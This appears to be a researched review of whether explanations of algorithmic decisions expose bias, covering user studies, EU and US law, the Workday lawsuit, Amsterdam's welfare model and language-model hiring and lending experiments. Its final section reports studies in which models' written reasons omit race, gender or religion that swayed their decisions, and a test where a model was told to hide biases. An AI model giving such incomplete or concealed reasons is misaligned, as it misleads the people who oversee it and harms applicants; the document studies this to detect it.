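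The researchers used two AI models, one with very little racial bias and one with a lot. Half of the participants with an AI also saw SHAP attributions, shown as colours behind each fact. For the more biased model, the colours consistently showed that the host being Black lowered the model's estimate by a relatively large amount. After exclusions, 459 participants remained.

The researchers divided each bid by the client's budget and compared the averages for Black and white hosts. The median participant bid less for Black hosts, by 0.4% of the budget with the less biased model and 8.2% with the more biased one. On a $200 budget, those differences are less than $1 and about $16. Participants again showed less bias than the AI that advised them.

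Explanations widened the gap from 1.1% of the budget (about $2) to 2.3% (about $5). In a pair of nearly identical listings with hosts of different races, the median gap was zero without explanations and 3.6% (about $7) with them. Both effects were significant. Explanations had a much smaller effect than the AI's bias across all ten listings, but a larger one for the pair (3.6 points against 2.4). Wang and colleagues suggest that people took the attributions as evidence of a hidden pattern in the market rather than as a warning.

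That is a reasonable conclusion for someone paid to guess prices. Even among listings matched on size, location and reviews, Black hosts charged $135 on average and white hosts $162. The incentive therefore rewarded participants for using race, much as the accuracy score did in the loan study. Lenders and employers may create the same incentive when they give staff targets for predicting outcomes. The results might have been different if the researchers had told or paid participants to treat hosts equally.

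The harm didn't last once the AI was removed. Participants' bids then showed no significant racial gap in any group. The researchers caution that ten bids without feedback may be too few for anyone to learn a prejudice, so this result is weak evidence about people who work with a biased model for years.

### What happens with professionals

People who assess others for a living may behave differently from laypeople who judge ten or twenty strangers online. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) reports a field experiment at a European public employment agency, where job counsellors assess how likely newly unemployed people are to stay out of work for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres saw a model's rating of low, medium or high risk for each person. They could keep or change this rating, and then scored their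 confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. Counsellors at three of the centres also saw the six features that most influenced the rating, according to SHAP.

The researchers fitted a simple model to the counsellors' final assessments to find which features the counsellors relied on. The seven most important included age, certain benefits and earlier long-term unemployment. They then compared confidence in cases where the SHAP output included at least four of these features with confidence in cases where it included none. This difference was 0.28 points higher at the centres with explanations than at those without. When they used cases with up to two of these features as the comparison instead, the effect was only 0.03 points.

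Counsellors therefore seem to have gained confidence when an explanation matched what they already believed, which is a form of confirmation bias. This could be unfair if those beliefs are unfair. For example, one of the features that led counsellors to raise the model's risk rating was citizenship of a country outside the European Union. When they had raised a rating, an explanation that named at least two such features increased their confidence by 0.27 compared with one that named none. However, the experiment measured confidence rather than fairness. Wan and colleagues describe how a confident counsellor might give more help to one of two people with equal needs, but they did not test whether any counsellor did so.

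The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The researchers tested significance by reshuffling individual assessments, and most of their results were significant at the 1% level. But they had assigned explanations to whole job centres, and there are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a test that reshuffled centres could never produce a p-value below 5%. Wan and colleagues reply that differences between the centres are unlikely to explain an effect that grows with the overlap between SHAP and the counsellors' beliefs. That argument is reasonable, but a study with more centres would be better.

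Recruiters did achieve fairer results than an algorithm in a more recent study, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which scored how evenly recruiting treated men and women (higher scores are fairer). The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. The score was 0.791 when recruiters decided which recommendations to pursue, and 0.813 when they searched manually. Manual searches were fairer when recruiters had looked at the recommendations first. These figures support human oversight, but they don't compare recruiters who saw explanations with recruiters who did not.

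### A study that found smaller gaps

The most favourable result comes from *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 48 Americans, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and asked them to grant or deny parole based on profiles from the COMPAS data. They copied each criminal history across both sexes and both races so that no group was more likely to reoffend than another, and added photographs to make any unconscious bias easier to observe.

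Every participant worked under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's racial bias. The chart showed how biased the model was overall, in which direction, and how much each feature contributed. It therefore explained the whole model's unfairness rather than why the model had made one prediction, so it was closer to the disclosures in the loan study than to SHAP or LIME.

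Both the recommendations and the bias were simulated. The recommendations were right half the time for every group. A random number generator produced the charts, half of which showed high bias and half low bias. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

For each participant, the researchers calculated the absolute difference in accuracy between male and female candidates and between Black and white candidates. The average differences were significantly smaller with the bias charts than without help. Overall accuracy was about 60% throughout.

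The difficulty is that participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI, and 32 with the charts. An absolute difference can't be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero, and chance matters more when there are fewer decisions. Suppose a completely unbiased participant has a probability $p$ of deciding correctly and sees $n$ candidates from each group. The expected gap is

$$E\left|\frac{X_1}{n}-\frac{X_2}{n}\right|=\sum_{i=0}^{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n}\frac{|i-j|}{n}\,P(i)\,P(j)\approx\sqrt{\frac{4p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

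where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the numbers of correct decisions in the two groups and $P(i)$ is the binomial probability of $i$ correct decisions out of $n$. With four candidates from each group and 60% accuracy, the average difference is 1.07 correct decisions out of four, or 27 percentage points. The same calculation for the other conditions gives the third row of the table.

| | Alone | AI advice | AI advice and bias chart |
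|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in total | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Decisions per group | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Gap from chance alone, in points | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Gap found between the sexes | 24 | 17 | 11 |
| Gap found between the races | 27 | 17 | 11 |

The gaps found are no larger than we would expect from an unbiased participant, and they shrink in nearly the same way. They can even be slightly smaller than the formula predicts, because it assumes that every case is equally hard, and results would vary less if half the cases in each group were easy and half were hard. The decline with the charts was a little steeper than expected by chance, so a small real effect is possible, but the number of decisions alone would produce most of the decline.

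Daish and colleagues were aware of the problem. They write that they ran a simulation with synthetic data before the experiment and found the variability introduced by the design to be "non-significant". They give no figures for this simulation, and its result is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. The significance tests on the real data don't settle the matter, because the averages would differ between conditions even if nobody were biased.

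The same objection applies to their other measures of fairness, which also use absolute differences. Some of these measures, such as the gap in how often participants denied parole to people who did not reoffend, use even fewer cases. When working alone, each participant saw only two such people of each race.

They also report that the charts improved precision, the share of parole denials that were correct, from 45% to 63%. With equal numbers of reoffenders and non-reoffenders and an accuracy of 60%, precision across all decisions must be above 50%. The 45% average suggests that calculating precision separately for each person also distorted the result because the numbers were small.

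The existing data could answer much of this. The researchers could sample 8 of the 32 decisions each participant made with the charts, balanced by sex, race and outcome, and compare them with the 8 decisions made alone. They could also report signed differences, such as accuracy for white candidates minus accuracy for Black candidates, which average zero for unbiased people however many decisions they make. Daish and colleagues used absolute differences because opposite biases in different participants would otherwise cancel out, which is a good reason to report both.

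### What a decisive experiment would need

A better experiment would give every participant the same number of decisions and randomly assign each participant to see no advice, advice alone, advice with an explanation, advice with a disclosure of bias, or advice with both. Showing disclosures only to some groups, instead of to everyone halfway through, would remove the effect of practice. The experiment should also swap the demographic groups between cases, as the rental study did with its paired listings, so that differences between the cases can't cause differences in decisions.

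Some participants should work with a biased model and others with a fair one. If an explanation makes people override both equally often, it has made them suspicious but no better at telling a biased model from a fair one. The researchers should also test both direct bias and bias through a proxy. They should know the true outcomes so that they can tell whether people corrected mistakes or only moved them from one group to another.

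Such a study would have to be large. Suppose each professional decides 20 cases from each of two groups, accepts about 60% of them, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the gap. The number of people they need in each arm is roughly

$$N=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{0.05^2},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{2\times0.6\times0.4}{20}=0.024$$

which gives about 150, or 750 professionals for all five arms with a single model. It would take more if the professionals also differed from one another in how biased they were, and more again if the researchers assigned whole offices, as in the job centre experiment. For that reason an agency that is about to introduce explanations anyway is probably best placed to run the experiment, by introducing them in randomly chosen offices first and recording what the staff decide.

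## What happened where explanations were required or built in?

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives some people a legal right to learn why a model scored them as it did. Article 22 protects people from significant decisions based solely on automated processing, unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or they have explicitly consented. Where the exception is a contract or consent, they can still contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

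### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court (the CJEU) decided what that phrase requires. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that indicated very good credit and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. Vienna's city council refused to enforce the ruling, and CK went back to court.

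An expert appointed by the second court thought CK should receive the data used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU ruled that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard, and a company must still give an explanation if its model is complicated. The judges suggested that the Austrian court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets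 or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's general exemption for trade secrets was therefore invalid.

The ruling should help people like CK find mistakes in their own records. It could occasionally expose direct discrimination too, for example if CK learned that she would have got the contract as a man. But the judgment doesn't specify which of the many possible counterfactuals a company must report, so a company could choose a harmless one.

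The right also applies only to automated decisions. The CJEU held in 2023 that a credit score counts as one if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. A score that only prompts an official to look at a file may not count.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act has no such condition. It covers decisions that organisations make using high-risk systems, which include many of those used for hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and public benefits. People significantly affected by a decision who believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed the Act's duties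 for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for some, August 2028. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties, so its start date is debatable. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so it may be of little use before December 2027.

The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them and to tell people when such a system is involved in a decision about them. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) finds that explanation methods can help with these duties but can't fulfil all of them.

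In the United States, lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons, and the regulation that implements it does not accept "you did not reach the qualifying score" as a reason. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also lets a lender name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

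### Why one refusal proves little

Suppose the school that refuses night students had to give reasons in the same way. Every refused applicant would get an accurate letter giving night study as the reason. But a student in group B could not tell from the letter that the school sends it to four times as many applicants from B as from A. A single explanation can be strong evidence of discrimination if it names a protected attribute or an obvious substitute for one. But to show that a neutral rule harms one group more than another, someone has to count how many people it affects in each group.

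*Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit about hiring software, shows that a court may expect data on more applicants than the plaintiff. According to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and that all of them rejected him, sometimes within hours. The judge dismissed the first version of the case in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), she found that Mobley's own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity caused by a specific employment practice.

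A rough calculation supports her. According to a Workday witness cited by the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through the company's software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance of success, someone who applied 100 times would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers. If they applied only for competitive jobs, with a 2% chance of success each time, the probability would be 13%. Without knowing how similar applicants fared, we can't tell whether a long run of rejections is suspicious, and reasons for each rejection wouldn't help much.

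Mobley then amended the complaint, and in July 2024 the judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those of disparate impact. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she now accepted that he had alleged a specific practice, screening by algorithm, and a resulting disparity. The law firm Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that she also accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

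In May 2025, the judge provisionally let people over 40 join the age claim as a group. Workday had objected that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers. She replied that such differences don't defeat a claim if the overall effect of a unified policy "can be proven through statistical evidence" (quoted in Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*). The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the tools screened them, that older applicants did worse, and that the tools caused the difference. Even then, a defendant can argue that the practice has a legitimate purpose.

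In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact, HR Dive reports. The judge disagreed, and in July she refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

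Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments against the plaintiffs' case. Workday says there is no evidence that its tools scored most of the 15,000. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, which was missing from the data, and declined to give an opinion on causation. It also says applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

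That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because more than nine in ten applications fail. Applicants would report mostly rejections from both sets of employers even if the tools discriminated. A better test would compare older with younger applicants. For example, 10% of younger and 9% of older applicants might reach an interview where the feature is off, compared with 10% and 6% where it is on. The feature would then be a likely cause of the larger gap, even though at least 90% of each group would fail in both cases. The missing ages are a more serious problem, because this comparison requires them.

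Individual explanations could still give the plaintiffs leads. Workday says its tools evaluate qualifications rather than protected characteristics. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race. If an explanation showed that the college had lowered his score, the plaintiffs would know which feature to investigate. But they could answer more of Workday's objections with an ordinary record of whom the tools scored and what the results were.

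### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam had both a readable model and figures for different groups. The city wanted the model, Smart Check, to predict which welfare applications deserved investigation, so that it could investigate fewer people and find more invalid applications among them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what happened to the system. The journalists, working with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, designed tests that the city ran on its own data. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the results rely partly on trust. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its earlier figures.

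The stakes for applicants were considerable. Investigators could ask for their bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes.

Smart Check was a readable model, an explainable boosting machine with 15 features. The city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists information about the applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. None of the features recorded gender or ethnic background, though the designers knew that some could be proxies for them. If an application scored above 0.56, Smart Check sent it for investigation.

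The city trained the model on past investigations, in which staff had labelled more than half of the applications as worth investigating. In everyday practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective, and they may have included the caseworkers' biases.

Lighthouse Reports gives four measures of fairness for the original model:

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
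|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a disadvantage for people who weren't Dutch, while the fourth shows one for people who were. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a sensible aim, but the measure depends on the base rate:

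$$\frac{\text{wrongly flagged}}{\text{whole group}}=\frac{\text{wrongly flagged}}{\text{nothing to investigate}}\times(1-\text{base rate})$$

The table implies that the labels marked 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others as worth investigating. If the city had lowered the 17.7% to 13.7% to make the groups equal on its chosen measure, a non-Dutch person with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch person in the same position. If the old caseworkers had been too suspicious of foreigners, the labels would have exaggerated the difference in base rates and helped to make this gap look fair.

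The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than people with it, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The caseworkers had also been biased, wrongly investigating women more often than men, but they seemed to wrongly investigate Dutch applicants more often than those with a foreign nationality.

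To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This weakens the link between nationality and the label, so features that act as proxies for nationality become less useful for predicting the label. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared on the test data. However, the gap in the fourth measure grew, and so did an existing gap between full-time parents and people without children.

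When base rates differ between groups, a model generally can't be equal on all of these measures at once, but a more accurate model can still narrow several of the gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in calling this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

In the summer of 2023, the city used the corrected model on live applications. (Lighthouse dates the pilot to June to August, and the register to April to July.) The bias had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and barely improved the chance that an investigation would find something. In late November, the city announced that it was giving up on the model.

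Lighthouse suggests that the threshold was too low, which is plausible because cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than in real life. A low threshold would explain the extra investigations, but not why the bias changed direction. Chance may have contributed, since the pilot lasted only three months.

### What the explanations added

According to the Algorithm Register, staff could see which data had led to a flag. One employee then checked whether the case was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. The explanations may have helped these employees with individual files, but neither the register nor Lighthouse gives evidence on this. The readable design probably also made it easier for the city to let outsiders examine its work.

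In Lighthouse's account, however, only figures for whole groups revealed the bias. Nationality wasn't one of the 15 features, so no explanation could mention it. If the model flagged a Dutch and a Moroccan applicant because of their housing, both would have seen the same reason. The explanations would have looked just as reasonable before the correction, after it and during the pilot, even though the direction of the bias changed.

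The readable structure could have helped the city find the source of a known gap. As with Shapley values, the city could have averaged each feature's contribution within each group and compared the averages. If housing accounted for most of the gap, the city could have asked whether housing was a fair reason for suspicion. The correction that Lighthouse describes instead changed the training weights, without addressing that question.

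The register entry also shows why results after launch matter. It still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than current practice and picks out cases better than staff do, although the pilot supported neither. The entry was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the city gave up on the model.

Rotterdam had a similar system and far fewer checks. *Rotterdam Risk Score* reports that the city scored welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021 and investigated those with the highest scores. People were not told whether the system had flagged them, or why, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). The city told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Journalists obtained the model and its training data under freedom of information laws and found that the model appeared to discriminate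 by gender and language skill. The cities differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show which precaution mattered most. But Amsterdam's group tests gave it a reason to stop after a few months, while Rotterdam used its system for four years without such tests.

### Aiming the explanation at the harm

Regulators can seldom examine every detail of a company's model, so they may have to rely on a summary. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask what that summary should contain. In their theory, a lender wants the most accurate predictions, while a regulator also wants a smaller gap between groups. The lender's model is too complicated for the regulator to read in full. The regulator sees only a linear summary of it, based on a few features, and can dictate the weights in that summary. The lender chooses everything else:

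$$\hat f(x)=\underbrace{x_S^{\top}\beta^{P}}_{\text{set by the regulator}}+\underbrace{r^{A}(x)}_{\text{left to the lender}}$$

Here $x_S$ contains the features in the summary, $\beta^P$ contains the weights the regulator chose, and $r^A(x)$ is the part of the lender's preferred model that the summary does not capture.

Most explanation tools try to capture as much of a model's behaviour as possible. Suppose the school adds an entrance test, which half of each group fails and which is unrelated to study hours. The model adds 0.50 to the risk for a failed test and 0.20 for night study. If the summary has room for one feature, the test is the obvious choice because it accounts for 86% of the variation in scores. But since both groups fail equally often, the 12-point gap between them comes entirely from night study. A regulator who controlled only the weight on the test could not reduce that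 gap.

Blattner and colleagues prove that, when the regulator's concern is a gap between groups, the best features for the summary are those that best predict group membership. They call this a *targeted* explainer, as opposed to an *agnostic* one that describes the model's average behaviour. They also show when a regulator should accept a complicated model with a summary instead of insisting on a simple model:

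$$\min_{\beta}E\big[(f-f^{P}-x_S^{\top}\beta)^2\big]<\min_{\beta}E\big[(f^{P}-x_S^{\top}\beta)^2\big]$$

The lender's ideal prediction is $f$ and the regulator's is $f^P$. The left side is small if a few features can describe the difference between the two, and the right side is large if a few features are not enough to predict well.

To test this, they used the credit files of about 300,000 Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's model, a set of boosted trees, predicted repayment from 518 features. The files didn't record race, so the researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses. They then simulated four policies, approving everyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%. Each summary or simple model used five features.

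| Policy | Gap in approvals | Gap in average score | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.55 points | 10.1 points | 0.0934 |
| Simple linear model only | 1.79 points | 6.2 points | 0.1103 |
| Agnostic explainer | 0.87 points | 4.6 points | 0.1025 |
| Targeted explainer | 0.04 points | 4.0 points | 0.1031 |

The agnostic explainer selected features that mostly describe past trouble with debt, such as the share of accounts on which the borrower had ever been late. The targeted explainer selected some of the same features but added signs of access to credit, such as the average limit on the borrower's cards. Both produced smaller gaps and errors than the simple model.

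Targeting almost eliminated the gap in approvals at this threshold, but the gap in average scores was only 0.6 points smaller than with the agnostic explainer. A lender that also uses scores to set interest rates would still treat the groups differently.

The comparison also puts simple models at some disadvantage, because it allows them only five features. A linear model with all 518 had an error of 0.0959, close to that of the boosted trees, so most of the simple models' extra error came from dropping features. The error under the targeted explainer, 0.1031, is the same as Blattner and colleagues report for a logistic regression that uses only a commercial credit score, though they describe the explainers' harm to the lender as small.

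In these simulations, the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does and knows in advance which harm to look for. An auditor in Amsterdam who had used such a tool to check for bias by nationality could easily have missed the growing gap for parents.

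## Do a language model's stated reasons reveal bias?

A bank or an employer can now describe a person to a language model in ordinary words, rather than in a table of features, and ask it to predict what the person will do and give reasons. Anyone can read these reasons, but they may leave out factors that changed the prediction.

### Predicting people from text

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a version of the language model Llama trained further on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, which record more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The researchers tested Centaur on participants it had not seen in training. Given a participant's choices so far, it assigned a typical probability of about 64% to their next choice, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists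 had designed for the specific tasks. This is a clear improvement, but choices in a laboratory game are very different from dropping out of school.

Other researchers build *digital twins*, which are language models that imitate one real person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the model's answers with the person's own in 19 new studies. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so on a scale from 1 to 7, answering 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The correlation measures how well the model distinguished people from one another.

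| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers, including those 14 | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The demographic facts, including race, sex, age and religion, provided nearly all of the small gain in accuracy. Peng and colleagues suspect that the twins mostly relied on stereotypes, although the correlation shows that the other answers helped a little. The twins were also not very good at estimating the average answer, since asking roughly ten real people would have worked about as well.

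Demographic facts helped even less in a follow-up to the Centaur study. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) added details such as age, gender, nationality and education to transcripts of experiments and found that this barely improved predictions of individuals' choices. They also found that training a model to be a helpful assistant made it worse at predicting people. This is a problem for a bank or an employer, because the models they can most easily buy have had that training.

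### Checking a reason against the prediction

A language model's stated reasons are text written by the same model that gives the answer, whereas LIME and SHAP attributions are calculated by a separate method. The model may write its reasons before its answer, as a *chain of thought*, or afterwards. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which such reasons can be unfaithful: they can be *incomplete*, omitting something that influenced the answer, or *unsound*, citing something that did not. Incomplete reasons are the main concern when looking for bias.

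The usual test starts by changing only a person's name or group. If the prediction changes, the researcher checks whether the stated reasons mention the name or group. In an early result of this kind, Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that social stereotypes sometimes influenced models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought.

Luo and colleagues reproduce an example from Matton and colleagues, who asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and candidate B a 26-year-old woman, and the model chose A in 26% of trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose A in 70%. In its explanations, the model cited the candidates' skills or ages in most trials and never cited gender. For example, it favoured the younger woman in one trial with the original pair for her problem-solving skills, and the older woman in one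 trial after the swap for her experience.

Two numbers summarise the mismatch for any fact $c$ in the question:

$$\text{effect}(c)=\text{Dist}(A,A_c),\qquad \text{mention}(c)=\Pr(\text{explanation credits }c)$$

$A$ is the distribution of answers to the original question, $A_c$ is the distribution after changing $c$, and Dist measures how far apart they are. For gender in the nursing example, the effect is 0.44 and the mention rate is zero. If the reasons were faithful, facts with large effects would have high mention rates.

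### One résumé, two names

Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran the most detailed hiring experiments, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took 111 real résumés from information technology and gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman. Seven main models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then decided whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against discrimination or bias, and the researchers averaged the results over the four.

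With a short, generic prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally, as earlier studies had found. When the researchers added a real company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from its careers page, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. With Meta's description, the three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

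Requiring those three models to reason in writing first removed the racial gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across the experiments, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender as a reason in the models' written reasoning. They searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it wherever a model showed a significant gap. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason step by step, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the name and pronouns, and again there was no acknowledgment of them in its reasoning.

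In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé. Both times it noted a military or government background and a résumé that could look more polished. It described Williams's skills as transferable but counted Baker's lack of experience at a modern technology company against him. A recruiter who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to object.

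Some of the 63 reversals may be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a language model can give different answers, and different reasons, when asked the same question twice. The difference in interview rates is therefore better evidence than any single pair that the names mattered. The usual prompt also asked for only one or two sentences of reasoning, which left little room to disclose bias. Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning about Williams and Baker, however, was much longer.

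The warnings against discrimination might have made disclosure less likely. Luo and colleagues tested something similar with multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as a remark that the user liked one of the answers. When the hint changed the answer, one model's explanations mentioned the hint about 23% of the time and another's 12%. After the researchers told the models to ignore the user's opinion, those figures fell to 2% and zero. Telling a model not to use a fact can evidently remove the fact from its explanation without removing all of the fact's influence on its answer.

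### Editing the model instead

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside the four models whose internals they could access. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, at each of its layers. The researchers ran each model on a separate set of invented scenarios and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction that corresponds to race or gender. During hiring decisions, they moved every activation to a neutral point along both directions:

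$$v'=v-\sum_{d}\big(\langle v,u_d\rangle-b_d\big)\,u_d$$

Here $v$ is an activation, $u_d$ is the direction for attribute $d$, and $\langle v,u_d\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along that direction. The neutral point $b_d$ is halfway between the two groups' averages. If one group averaged 5 along the race direction and the other averaged 1, the edit would move every activation to 3 along that direction.

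The edit usually brought the gaps below 1 point and always below 2.5. It also worked when the résumés had no names but listed an alumni network at a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or at a mostly white one, such as Emory. So, unlike LimeOut, the edit reduced the influence of a proxy that nobody had specified.

The table shows the side effects. The first column gives the change in score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the others give the share of candidates accepted with the realistic prompts.

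| Model | Change in MMLU score | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 points | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 points | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 points | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 points | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks say that the changes in acceptance mainly reflect the correction of bias. That can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Even if the gaps by race and gender were both 12 points, the largest reported for any model, and added together, raising everyone to the most favoured group's rate would increase overall acceptance by only 12 points. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient as well as more even-handed, so an employer would need to check whom it now accepts.

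The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have. The tests covered only two races and two genders, and somebody has to choose the attributes in advance.

### Searching for unmentioned influences

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for attributes that nobody thought to check. Their method works as follows:

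1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests facts that might influence a decision.
2. It writes instructions for adding each fact to an application or removing it, which produces pairs that should otherwise match.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
4. The method reports a fact if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction but the reasons cite it in no more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

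The researchers applied this to seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. Gender had an unmentioned effect in five models for hiring and five for loans. Unmentioned effects of gender always favoured women, and those of race or ethnicity always favoured the minority group. The effects in hiring were about 3 to 5 points. They also found influences that earlier studies had not covered, such as formal writing and English proficiency in loan applications.

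In one case, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan. The stated reason for rejecting one version was the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, while the stated reason for approving the other was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. The approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions, but the stated reasons cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs of versions where the decision changed.

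To check the method, the researchers told a model to apply certain biases and hide them. The method found 85% of these biases. It can miss influences that the first model doesn't suggest, and the edited pairs sometimes differ in more than the intended fact. Arcuschin and colleagues also stress that an unmentioned influence isn't necessarily unfair. For example, a bank might defend a preference for clearly written applications.

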